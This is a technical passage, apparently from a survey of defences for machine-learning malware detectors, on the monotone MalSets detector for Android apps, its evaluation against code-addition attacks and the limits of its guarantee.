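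*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reduced the drawbacks of the guarantee for Android apps. Its detector, MalSets, uses multiple-instance learning, which treats an app as a bag of separate features and looks for any that suggest malware. MalSets converts the text of each feature into a list of numbers, then keeps the highest number in each position across the whole app. Adding a feature can raise these maximums but can't lower them. The score is a sum of the maximums, with weights that are never negative, so it can't fall either.

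Older monotone detectors use only a fixed list of features chosen during training. MalSets can use any feature, including ones that first appear years later, so it has more evidence to replace the benign evidence it must ignore.

Herzog and colleagues trained MalSets on apps from 2021 and tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, with monthly updates. Five attacks, one of them white-box, added up to 100 pieces of benign code to each malicious app. None evaded MalSets. A failed attack needs a control to show that it can beat a weaker detector. Here, the white-box attack evaded a version of MalSets without the monotone final step 96.5% of the time. The experiment used precomputed effects of the added code on the features, but for MalSets the theorem covers any addition that leaves the original features in place.

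The constraint lowered the F1 score on unaltered apps from 0.481 to 0.384, a loss of about a fifth. The best earlier monotone detector in the comparison scored 0.239, but 0.384 is still low. The 0% evasion rate also excludes malware that MalSets had missed before the attack.

Whether the loss is worth it depends on how many attackers alter their files. When every malicious app was altered and the monthly updates included the altered apps, the unconstrained version's F1 score fell to between 0.303 and 0.367, depending on the extent of the changes, while MalSets stayed at 0.384. With few such attackers, the unconstrained version would catch more malware for about the same number of false alarms.

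### What the guarantee covers

The proof makes no assumption about what the attacker knows, so additions could not lower a monotone detector's score even if the vendor published the design, the features and every weight. This is about as close to Kerckhoffs's ideal as a malware detector can get. Few of the defences in the earlier sections would still work after that much disclosure. Even Gmail's scrambled version of Magika depends on keeping a key and the trained parameters private.

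But the guarantee covers only the changes in its model, and Herzog and colleagues leave out attacks that remove or disguise features. They also note that monotonicity doesn't stop an attacker from corrupting the training data. If an attacker encrypts part of an app so that the feature extractor can't read it, the features in that part disappear and the score can fall. The first check also has to change, because the theorem means that unlimited additions will never bring the success rate against MalSets to 100%. An attack that may also remove features should still reach 100%.

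The 40 Windows features have a similar limit. Gimenez and colleagues chose them to resist an attacker who doesn't have the malware's source code, such as a criminal who rents ready-made malware. The person who wrote the malware can remove a suspicious import and rebuild the program.

Other certificates limit the size of the change instead of its type. Randomised smoothing, for example, takes a vote over many randomly altered copies of a file and proves that no sufficiently small change can reverse the result. Gimenez and colleagues consider a size limit unrealistic for malware, because attackers can make changes as large as they like, and they report that smoothing significantly lowered the accuracy of a Windows detector. Carlini and colleagues point out that such proofs also usually cover only the examples that somebody has checked. The monotone guarantee, by contrast, covers every file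 that the detector flags, including files that nobody has seen yet.

In a layered pipeline, one monotone layer can protect the final decision if its alarm always blocks the file. The guarantee fails if an earlier layer can clear the file first, as in the faster versions of OBELISK, or if the pipeline lets through files that crash the monotone layer. An evaluator should test both cases separately, along with attacks that remove or hide features, because the proof covers none of them.
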